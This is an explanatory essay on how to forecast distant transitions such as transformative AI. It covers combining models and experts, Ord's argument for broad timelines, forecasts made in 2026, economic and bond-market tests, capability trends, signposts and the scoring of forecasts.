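Allowing for model error raises very low probabilities, lowers very high ones, and hardly changes those in the middle unless the chance of error is large. Nobody knows how likely an event is if the model is wrong, but other models can help. For example, Roodman's model could be wrong because bottlenecks bind or because population shrinks first. The forecaster can estimate each of these cases separately and guess only for the remaining cases.

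Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might also be wrong, and they work out what follows. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that one in a million is correct, the overall probability is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times higher than the report's figure.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

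Combining experts differs slightly from combining models, because each expert has usually combined several considerations already. Suppose one expert gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. The plain average is 25.5%. Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds, which for two experts is the same as taking the square root of the product of their odds. The odds here are 1 and 1/99, so the pooled odds are about 0.1 and the pooled probability is about 9%.

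Averaging probabilities is correct if one of the two experts has the right model and the forecaster can't tell which. The mixture table uses this method, which follows from the same law as the model-error formula. It also keeps a timing distribution consistent, which averaging log-odds does not. Suppose the first expert gives 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, while the second gives 1% and 5%. The average probabilities are 5.5% and 27.5%, which leaves 22% for the decade between. Averaging the experts' own figures for that decade, 40% and 4%, also gives 22%. Averaging log-odds gives 3.2% and 18.7%, which leaves 15.4% for the decade, but averaging the log-odds of the experts' decade figures gives 14.3%.

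The case for averaging log-odds is that very low probabilities can carry information that plain averaging ignores. If the second expert changed her answer from 1% to 0.01%, she would be claiming far stronger evidence, yet the plain average would fall only from 25.5% to 25.0%. The log-odds average would fall from 9% to 1%.

Averaging log-odds also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both experts see evidence that is four times as likely if the event is coming than if it is not. They move to 80% and about 4%, which average to 42%. Applying the same evidence directly to the original 25.5% average gives 58%. With log-odds, the result is 29% whether the update comes before or after the averaging. A forecaster who averages probabilities can remove the discrepancy by also raising the first expert's weight from 50% to 71%, because that expert had given the evidence a higher probability.

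Averaging log-odds can let one overconfident source decide the result. Pooling Roodman's 10^-69 with a sceptic's 50% gives about 3 × 10^-35, and a source that gives zero forces the result to zero regardless of the others. Averaging the probabilities directly is therefore safer for models, whose extreme figures leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong. Log-odds make more sense for people who have already allowed for their own errors and whose low probabilities have a good record, but few forecasters of distant transitions have such a record.

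### What agreement is worth

Neither rule accounts for why the experts agree. Suppose two forecasters each start with a 10% probability, see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, and end at 50%. Both kinds of average give 50%, which is right if the forecasters read the same report. But if their evidence was independent, someone who had seen all of it would apply both likelihood ratios to the initial 10% and arrive at 90%.

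Statisticians have a simple formula for averages of experts who share sources. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as just under two. After the first few, adding someone who works from different evidence improves the forecast more than adding people who work from the same evidence.

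In a recent example from AI forecasting, METR, which assesses AI risks, published a report on the AI company Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Several prominent forecasters soon gave much earlier dates. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so most of the forecasters who moved their dates could not check it. These forecasters also belong to what the magazine calls a small world. An outsider who sees ten of them move their dates should therefore count this as somewhat more than one independent piece of evidence, but much less than ten.

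Different methods can depend on one another in the same way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will take over AI research, using several simple extrapolations and a larger model. All of the results fall between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. One of the extrapolations is a simplified version of the larger model, and the February date comes from keeping only the runs of the larger model that match METR's estimate. Several of the others use what Anthropic has reported about its own work. If METR and Anthropic have both overestimated how much AI speeds up research, most of these dates are too early.

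### Ord's argument for a broad distribution

Toby Ord applies this kind of reasoning to AI in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. He argues that well-informed people disagree so much about the date that nobody should hold a narrow range. A forecaster who did would have to think it very unlikely that certain peers see things more clearly than she does, although among equals that happens half the time. Many of these people also come from different fields and have evidence or rules of thumb that no one person can judge well.

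Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are broad, even when their reputations suggest otherwise. In 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast to adopt.

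His own median is 2038 for the arrival of AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval is 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance that such AI arrives by early 2029 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century or never arrives.

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI very soon. His distribution at the time for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028. But it gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median was 2030. *Broad Timelines* divides the distribution by American presidential terms.

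| Presidential term | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later or never | 24% | 100% |

The event is more likely to happen in the next term than in any other, but it is still more likely to fall outside that term. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood the distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He admits this summary undersells the forecast, but prefers it to "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

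### Forecasts of AI from 2026

Kokotajlo's distribution is already out of date. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has moved its forecasts in both directions within a year. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that the project's December 2025 model gave May 2031 for an AI that can do almost all software development by itself, about four years later than the previous model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then brought dates forward. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a similar milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming.

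The largest change came after METR's report. Lifland's own median had been about 2030 for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on entirely than on the best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November he and his colleagues forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

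These forecasts assume no slowdown, so an overall forecast must also account for the chance of one. If a reader gives the AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, their overall forecast should be 45%.

In August, the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the speedup they now infer from METR's report. If that inference is right, the model failed badly, which is a reason to trust its equations less. The February 2027 date comes from keeping those equations and discarding the runs that didn't match. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure and reached no firm conclusion, so a forecaster who uses that date should give it a modest weight.

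In April and May, the panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median year for AGI was 2050. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The median year assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, an outcome to which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% and the panel's unconditional median would be later.

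Forecasts on the site Metaculus fall in between. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*, Metaculus users in early 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In late July the site showed October 2032 for its "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version. The stronger definition includes physical skill, such as assembling a complicated model car, which the institute's definition leaves out.

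| Forecast, 2026 | Event | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| *Broad Timelines*, March | AI could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May | AI outperforms top-tenth professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Astral Codex Ten, June | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
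| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system", including physical skills | Median October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers make human ones unnecessary | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Only the last of these came after METR's report. The events differ, so a mixture of all five would be too broad for any one of them. Other forecasts can't be used. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027", but Lee points out that it doesn't define AGI.

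Some readers of METR's report don't accept the November dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than test results suggest, and that the gap between OpenAI's real tasks and the forecasts grew from June to October. His explanation is plausible because tests favour tasks with a clear right answer. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so it is hard to tell whether he and METR are describing the same thing.

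### Whether breadth avoids the evidence

Disagreement among experts doesn't justify a broad distribution by itself, because experts disagree about almost every hard question. A forecaster who relied on disagreement alone would never have to decide whose evidence is better, and she could keep the same range for years while the evidence changed. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes people who changed their forecast dates because of METR's report. He thinks they should have changed them months earlier, since the companies had already been describing the same acceleration.

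Ord's claim that peers are right half the time also assumes that they are equally reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He finds that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give superforecasters less weight on the next year or two of AI, but a much weaker reason to do so for dates decades away, because a forecaster can be right about the pace of progress and still be wrong about how much more is needed.

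A broad distribution still commits Ord to specific probabilities. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, far more than someone who thinks it impossible would allow, but far less than the November forecasts imply. He also denies that uncertainty lets people choose any date they like from the credible range. He writes that a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't erupt.

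The objection does succeed against a forecaster who can't explain why her distribution is wide. The mixture table lets her explain it. Nearly all of its 28% chance by 2030 comes from the first model, in which AI research speeds itself up. If new measurements convinced her that this feedback was weak, she might cut the model's weight from 35% to 10% and scale up the others, and the chance by 2030 would fall to 12%. If they convinced her that the feedback was strong and she doubled the weight, the chance would rise to 51%. Someone who had drawn the same curve freehand because the experts disagreed would have no weights to adjust in response to the measurements.

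## Deciding what evidence should change the estimate

A new observation should change the weights on a set of models only if the models gave it different probabilities. Before looking at new data, a forecaster can write down how likely each possible result is under each model. She should also check that at least one result would lower her confidence in the model she favours, because if none would, no result can support it.

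A single observation rarely bears on the direction, the mechanism, the date and the end state. The survey that found 1.7 births per woman in the Philippines, against the UN's 1.9, brings forward the likely date of the country's population peak but doesn't explain why people want fewer children. The finding that births are also falling among less educated people weakens the usual explanation for the decline, but not the evidence that the decline is happening. A lasting recovery in a country that had spent decades below 1.5 births per woman would mainly change the forecast of where the fall ends. Evidence about an end state can take decades to arrive. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, three different futures look the same for 75 years.

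### Updating when nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster trusts two models equally. Model A gives a transition a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and model B gives it 15%. If 2035 ends without the transition, that outcome had a 30% chance under A and an 85% chance under B. Her weight on A therefore falls from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.85), or 26%, and her weight on B rises to 74%.

She can then forecast the next decade. Suppose A had originally given an 85% chance of the transition by 2045 and B 30%. Given that it hadn't happened by 2035, A implies a 50% chance by 2045 and B about 18%. With the new weights, her forecast is 26%. With the old equal weights, it would have been 34%, because she would have updated each model's probabilities but not her trust in the models.

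The same method works on one person's distribution. When Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential terms, the term ending in January 2029 had a 28% probability. If that term passes without the event, a reader can remove the 28% and divide each remaining probability by 72%. The next term then has 49%, the one after it 18%, and "later or never" 33%. Kokotajlo has since changed his forecast, but the arithmetic applies to any such distribution.

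His median for this event was 2030, and the update would move it about three years, to just after January 2033, even though nobody had changed an assumption. A receding date therefore doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad. It is a bad sign if the date recedes while the probability of "much later or never" stays the same, but here that probability rises from 24% to 33%.

A model with no timing distribution can't lose credence in this way. Bostrom's conjecture about technology, for example, gives no probability that a particular capability will still be missing in 2035, so there is nothing to put into the formula. Its supporters can keep believing it however many decades pass without the capability, but they can't claim credit if it arrives in 2033, or use the conjecture to fill in any figure in a table of dates. Its only use in a mixture is to help divide the probability between "some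 day" and "never".

They could try to repair this by spreading the model's probability evenly over the next thousand years, which gives a 1% chance of arrival by the end of 2035. If the repaired model starts with the same weight as model A and the transition hasn't arrived by then, its weight rises to 77%. If the transition has arrived, its weight falls to about 1%, even though it was right about the direction, because spreading the probability so broadly still commits the model to a low chance of early arrival.

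### Nordhaus's tests

Forecasters can learn sooner by looking for early signs of a transition than by waiting for a deadline to pass. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for such signs in ordinary economic statistics. He defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year, brought about by computers and software that can replace human work.

Whether growth speeds up or slows in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, adding machines makes labour the bottleneck, capital's share of income falls, and growth slows. If it is above 1, capital's share rises as machines get better and cheaper, and growth speeds up. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the assumptions behind a typical run: labour is constant,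 technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25.

A simplified calculation shows why the result is slow. If labour is constant, output growth equals the growth rate of effective capital multiplied by capital's share of income. If effective capital grows by 10% a year, output grows by 4% when that share is 40% and by 8% when it is 80%. At an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises by about 1.9% a year, so the move from 40% to 80% takes about 94 years. Faster growth would also fund more investment, which would shorten that time. Growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation is constant.

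Each of Nordhaus's tests compares a prediction of this kind with mostly American data. He changed the list of tests when he revised the paper, and the table covers the tests from both versions.

| Quantity | What should happen as a singularity nears, and why | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1, or scarce labour holds output back | Ambiguous |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up, since faster growth is the singularity itself | Growth was slowing |
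| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% as machines take over work | Rising by about half a percentage point a year, so about a century away |
| Price of capital goods | Falls fast, because machines make machines | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster as cheap capital piles up | Slowly falling |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises until it dominates | Rising, but more than a century from dominance |
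| Wages | Growth speeds up, because each worker has far more capital to work with | Growth was slowing |
| Productivity outside information technology | Surges, if statistics miss improvements in computers and software | No broad surge up to 2014 |

The last test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who thought official statistics were missing a productivity boom in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus accepted that they understate growth in some sectors, and gave mobile phones as a clear example. But other industries buy many computers and programs as inputs. If those inputs were improving faster than the statistics show, the industries using them would have appeared to produce much more from the same recorded inputs, and they did not.

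The wage test is consistent with a capital share that approaches 100%. In the model, workers' share of total income shrinks toward zero, but the total grows so fast that their pay still rises. A forecaster who looked only for falling wages would therefore not be testing this model.

Two of Nordhaus's tests were positive, but both put the singularity about a century or more away, and he concluded that it was not near. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant said that based on this sort of economic evidence alone, he would probably give a singularity less than a 50% chance by 2100. He also thought that both acceleration and the lack of it tend to persist, so the past forty or so years of slow growth could delay the date in a model like Roodman's by another 20 to 40 years. But he didn't think the tests were inherently more trustworthy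 than Roodman's model, because they use a fairly small amount of short-term data and make stronger assumptions about how technological change would look.

A more serious weakness is that the tests are designed to detect a transition that has already begun, through gradual substitution of capital for labour. Suppose someone in 2015 expected AI to remain a minor part of the economy until about 2030 and then learn to do most jobs within a few years. She would have predicted the same results Nordhaus found, because nothing in the data would have changed yet. The elasticity might also change, since a machine that can do a whole job replaces a worker more easily than one that does part of it. The tests are therefore good evidence that a singularity was not already under way, but only weak evidence against one that starts suddenly.

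### The figures for 2025 and 2026

A forecaster can repeat some of the tests with recent statistics. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 2.1%, so growth has only returned to normal. It would have to be much higher to pass the productivity test.

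Quarterly productivity figures are too noisy to show a modest effect of AI. Over the five quarters to autumn 2026, the annualised growth rates were roughly 5.2%, 1.6%, 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6%. If quarters vary that much independently, a three-year average still has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If AI were adding half a point a year to productivity growth, the gain would therefore be no larger than the standard error after three years. The bureau also revises its figures, and it raised growth in the second quarter of 2026 from an initial 1.4% to 2.1%.

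A single good year is no more reliable as evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared US growth with the acceleration that Kurzweil had predicted. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In a 2024 book, Kurzweil called the missing productivity growth a puzzle for his thesis.

The income test looks more interesting. Labour's share of output was 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), and it fell to 53.0% by the third quarter of 2026. If the rest counts as capital's share, that share rose from 46.2% to 47.0% in nine months. At that pace it would reach 80% in about 31 years, compared with about 66 years at the pace Nordhaus found.

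But nine months is far too short a period to extrapolate, and much of the change had little to do with machines. In the second quarter of 2026, the prices of business output rose at an annual rate of 7.0% while hourly pay rose at 2.7%. On those preliminary figures, productivity growth explains only about a quarter of the fall in labour's share over those three months, and the rest came from prices rising faster than pay. The part that doesn't go to labour also includes taxes and ordinary profits. On the wage test, hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, which is not an acceleration.

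Investment affects the tests only through the stock of capital it builds up. Suppose information technology makes up 10% of a country's capital and grows by 50% a year, while the rest grows by 2%. Its share reaches 14% after one year and 43% after five. A lasting boom would therefore make Nordhaus's projection useless, since he based it on growth between 1960 and 2012. To show that the investment had paid off, the new capital would also have to earn a rising share of income, and by Jones and Tonetti's figures the share of American business income paid to computers has fallen since 2000.

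### The interest-rate test

Economic statistics describe the recent past, but prices in financial markets depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to find out whether investors expect transformative AI. They argued that real rates should rise if investors expect AI either to speed up growth enormously or to kill everyone.

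People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. In both cases lenders demand a higher return before they will give up spending today. The standard formula, with a term for the risk of extinction, is:

r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer the present for its own sake, g is the expected growth of consumption, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. The constant γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 1.5%, the rate is 2.5%. Expected growth of 10% a year would raise it to 11%. With growth of 1.5% and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the rate would be 7.5%.

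Nobody is certain of either outcome, so suppose investors give a probability p that, by the time a 30-year bond pays out, they will be dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters to them. The bond is then worth about 1 − p times its usual price, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/30.

| Probability of explosion or extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
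| 20% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5.4 |

When Chow and colleagues wrote, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either markets are good at combining information and transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating it and investors who knew better could profit. In their academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, they measured real rates using surveys of expected inflation in many countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

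Going by the table, low interest rates are hard to reconcile with a market that gives transformative AI an 80% chance within 30 years, but they are weaker evidence against a market that gives it 20%. A 20% chance would add less than a percentage point to yields, and inflation policy or government borrowing could easily hide an increase that small.

Another objection is that pension funds and insurers buy long bonds to match payments they have promised, whatever they think about AI. The few investors who expect a transformation can bet on higher rates, but they gain only if other people change their minds before the event, because money would be useless after extinction and hardly needed if there were abundance. So the argument that informed traders will correct a wrong price is weaker here than usual.

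In the formula, fear of extinction gives a person an incentive to save less, because a dollar she saves, unlike one she spends today, is useless if she doesn't survive. The incentive exists even if, as some people also argue, she might keep saving for the futures in which she survives because her decisions matter only in those, which fairly describes how many people behave.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth meant only more of the same goods, extra money would matter less to richer people. But if it brought expensive treatments that added healthy decades to life, people might want to save more to afford them.

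People might also save because they expect wealth to determine who controls AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which automation moves income from workers to the owners of AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to be rich by then and accept lower returns on productive capital. Even so, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. If people expect AI's benefits to be divided this way, the test would be more sensitive than Chow and colleagues assumed.

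### Bond yields around AI releases

A market's reaction to news is easier to interpret than the level of interest rates, which has many causes. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how US bond yields reacted to new AI models. In a first sample, from 2023 and 2024, they found that long-term yields on ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds and on corporate bonds fell around major releases and stayed lower for weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) extended the study to 30 releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025, and government bond yields again fell.

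As *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains, theory predicts that expected abundance and expected extinction should both raise long-term real rates, not lower them. In a simple model, a fall in rates means that investors have become more pessimistic about growth. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that this fully explains the fall. The asset manager PIMCO suggests that AI could lower rates because worried people save more and want safer assets, and because investors expect government finances to improve.

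Because investors don't know whether AI will make them richer or poorer, bond yields can fall even as they come to think transformative AI is more likely. In the bond calculation, suppose they give a 20% chance to an explosion that makes them too rich to care about the payment, and a 10% chance to a future in which their consumption halves, perhaps because AI takes their jobs or ruins their businesses. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to them in that bad future. The bond is then worth 0.7 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.1 times its usual value, and its yield falls by 0.3 percentage points. Without the bad future, the same chance of an explosion would have raised the yield by 0.7 points.

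Andrews and Farboodi also report that the falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. This makes a coincidence less likely, although 30 releases are not many, and other news also moves bonds over several weeks. The study is moderate evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it gives almost no information about dates. A forecaster who would have called a rise in yields a sign of expected growth can't treat a fall as equally good evidence unless she specified beforehand what would cause it.

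### Capability trends

Tests of AI systems give much faster feedback than economic data. The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a system can complete with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. The other main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both measure performance on tasks that researchers can set and mark, so they are good evidence about the pace of progress on such tasks but much weaker evidence about how far AI still has to go.

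In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained how these measurements had led Kokotajlo to move his forecast for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, because a new version of METR's test showed a faster trend and new models had stayed on that trend. He had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and had lowered the 80% horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one.

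A simple calculation separates the effects of the two changes. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour today, growth is exponential, and a working year has 2,000 hours. With a doubling every 5.5 months, reaching three working years takes 69 months. A four-month doubling time cuts this to 50 months, and also lowering the requirement to one year cuts it to 44. Their model is more complicated, but in this version about three-quarters of the shift comes from measurement and a quarter from one person's impression of a new system. Both can be good reasons to update, but only the measurement is easy for someone else to check.

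By August the same group was less happy with this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or even whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the trend should speed up as AI improves, and the choice can change the forecast date a great deal.

They now prefer *coding uplift*, which is how much faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly the gain above normal speed doubles and extend the trend. If programmers work twice as fast today and the gain doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast in six months, five times in a year and nine times in 18 months. Coding uplift is closer to the mechanism than a test score, but companies can measure it only roughly and outsiders can seldom check it. The group also uses revenue,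 which is easier to verify but depends on prices and competition as well as what AI can do.

A test loses value as evidence when systems start to pass nearly all of it. Suppose a test's longest tasks take a person 20 hours, and a system's odds of success halve whenever the length of a task doubles. A system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete about 67% of the longest tasks, and one with a horizon of 160 hours would complete about 89%. If there are only ten such tasks, the expected scores are about seven and nine. Luck or one badly written task could hide this fourfold difference in ability, which is equal to eight months of progress at the recent pace. The scores would still show that both systems are good, but they could no longer help us choose between a forecast of steady progress and one of acceleration.

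This is less of a problem for an index that combines many tests, because researchers can add harder tests as systems master the old ones. But the index's points have no natural meaning outside it, and Cunningham and colleagues could only roughly estimate how much each point adds to AI research.

Continued progress is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the fast model gives a 90% chance that the next doubling will take less than six months and the slow model gives 60%, a doubling in that time favours the fast model by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A doubling that took a year would favour the slow model by a ratio of at least 4.

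A reliable measure of AI capability may still not predict economic effects. Bottlenecks can limit output even when AI does most tasks well, and companies, regulators and customers take time to change what they do. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this delay a "diffusion gap". He compares it with a second gap, between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outthinks the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives the second gap a 25% chance of lasting less than a year, 50% of less than four years and 75% of less than ten, and he expects it to be shorter than the diffusion gap. If he is right, AI could far surpass people before ordinary productivity statistics reflect what earlier systems could do. In that case, weak productivity growth is good evidence that economic change will be slow but poor evidence that AI progress will be.

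### A table of signposts

A *signpost* is an observation chosen in advance that triggers a change of estimate or plan. Each signpost needs a likelihood ratio so that the forecaster knows how far to move the estimate. A ratio of 1.5 raises a 50% probability to 60%, a ratio of 3 to 75%, and a ratio of 10 to 91%. The forecaster can multiply the ratios of several signposts only if each provides independent evidence. Time horizons, Epoch's index and AI revenue may all rise because of the same new model, and counting them as three separate confirmations would make the forecaster far too confident.

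In the table below, the first two ratios come from the example mixture for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the third comes from the earlier claim about low fertility. The others are rough judgments, which a forecaster should replace with her own before the results come in.

| Signpost | What it separates | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2030 | AI research that speeds itself up, from progress slowed by bottlenecks | 14 for self-acceleration |
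| AI can't do this by the end of 2030 | The same two models | About 3 for bottlenecks |
| Three or more countries with fertility below 1.5 average above 2.1 over five years before 2050 | Recovery, from lasting low fertility | 8 for recovery |
| Outside auditors at several AI companies find that AI has tripled the speed of research | Strong feedback in AI research, from weak feedback | About 5 for strong feedback |
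| METR's time horizon takes a year to double, on a test that systems haven't saturated | Late dates for automated programming, from early ones | About 4 for late dates |
| The time horizon keeps doubling every four months | The same dates | About 1.5 for early dates |
| US productivity grows by more than 4% a year for three years | A large economic effect of AI, from an ordinary upswing | About 10 for a large effect |
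| US productivity growth stays near 2% until 2030 | Slow economic change, from fast; hardly bears on capability | About 2 for slow change |
| Labour's share of US output falls below 50% by 2030 | Easy replacement of workers, from weak links | About 1.5 for easy replacement, because prices and profits also move the share |
| 30-year real yields rise by two points without a matching rise in government borrowing | Investors who expect a transformation, from investors who don't | About 3 for expecting one |
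| Long-term yields keep falling around AI releases | Investors who follow AI, from investors who ignore it | About 2 for following it; about 1 for any date |

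## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

A likelihood ratio can compare two forecasters just as it compares two models. Suppose that some years ago one person gave a transition a 20% chance of arriving by now, another gave it 60%, and it hasn't arrived. Neither date forecast can be fully scored yet, because both people allowed for a later arrival or none, but we can already score the part that covers the years up to now.

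The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The first forecaster gave an 80% chance of no arrival by now, so she scores ln 0.8, or −0.22. The second gave it 40% and scores ln 0.4, or −0.92. A perfect score is 0. Some researchers drop the minus sign, so lower numbers are better.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes a probability is 60% has an expected score of −0.67 if she reports 60% and −0.98 if she reports 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

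The gap between two log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Here the gap is 0.69, or ln 2, so the result favours the first forecaster by a ratio of 2. After years of waiting, a reader who had trusted the two equally would raise the first forecaster's weight only from 50% to 67%.

While a transition is pending, the score also favours whoever gave it the lowest probability. A forecaster who gave it zero probability has a perfect score until it happens, when the score falls to minus infinity.

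Scoring the same forecast more often doesn't add evidence. A 20% chance of a transition within ten years, spread evenly, is a hazard of about 2.2% a year. Each year without the transition then gets a log score of −0.022, and ten such years add up to −0.22, the same as scoring the ten-year forecast once at the end.

### Milestones and conditional questions

Forecasters learn faster from many questions than from one. Suppose the two people disagree in the same way, 20% against 60%, about ten independent questions, and the true probability is 60% for each. The second forecaster will have the better total score about 95% of the time, compared with 60% for a single question.

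Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is an example of a forecast that needs milestones. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance, and its author wishes Anthropic had also made intermediate predictions. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, that outcome will favour a 6% forecast over a 50% forecast by a likelihood ratio of less than 2. Several missed intermediate predictions could have given readers more evidence, and sooner.

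A milestone is useful for comparing forecasters only if they disagree about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. But someone can also expect a later date because she thinks the tests are a poor guide to human-level AI. According to Epoch AI, disagreement about how well the tests track human-level AI is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize. They could agree about every test score for years, and the scores would not show which of them is right about the date.

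Conditional questions can reveal a disagreement between forecasters who give the same overall probability. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006.

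| Question | Forecaster who doubted the regime | Forecaster who doubted the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Does the regime survive? | −1.61 | −0.11 |
| If so, does it get the bomb? | −0.11 | −1.61 |
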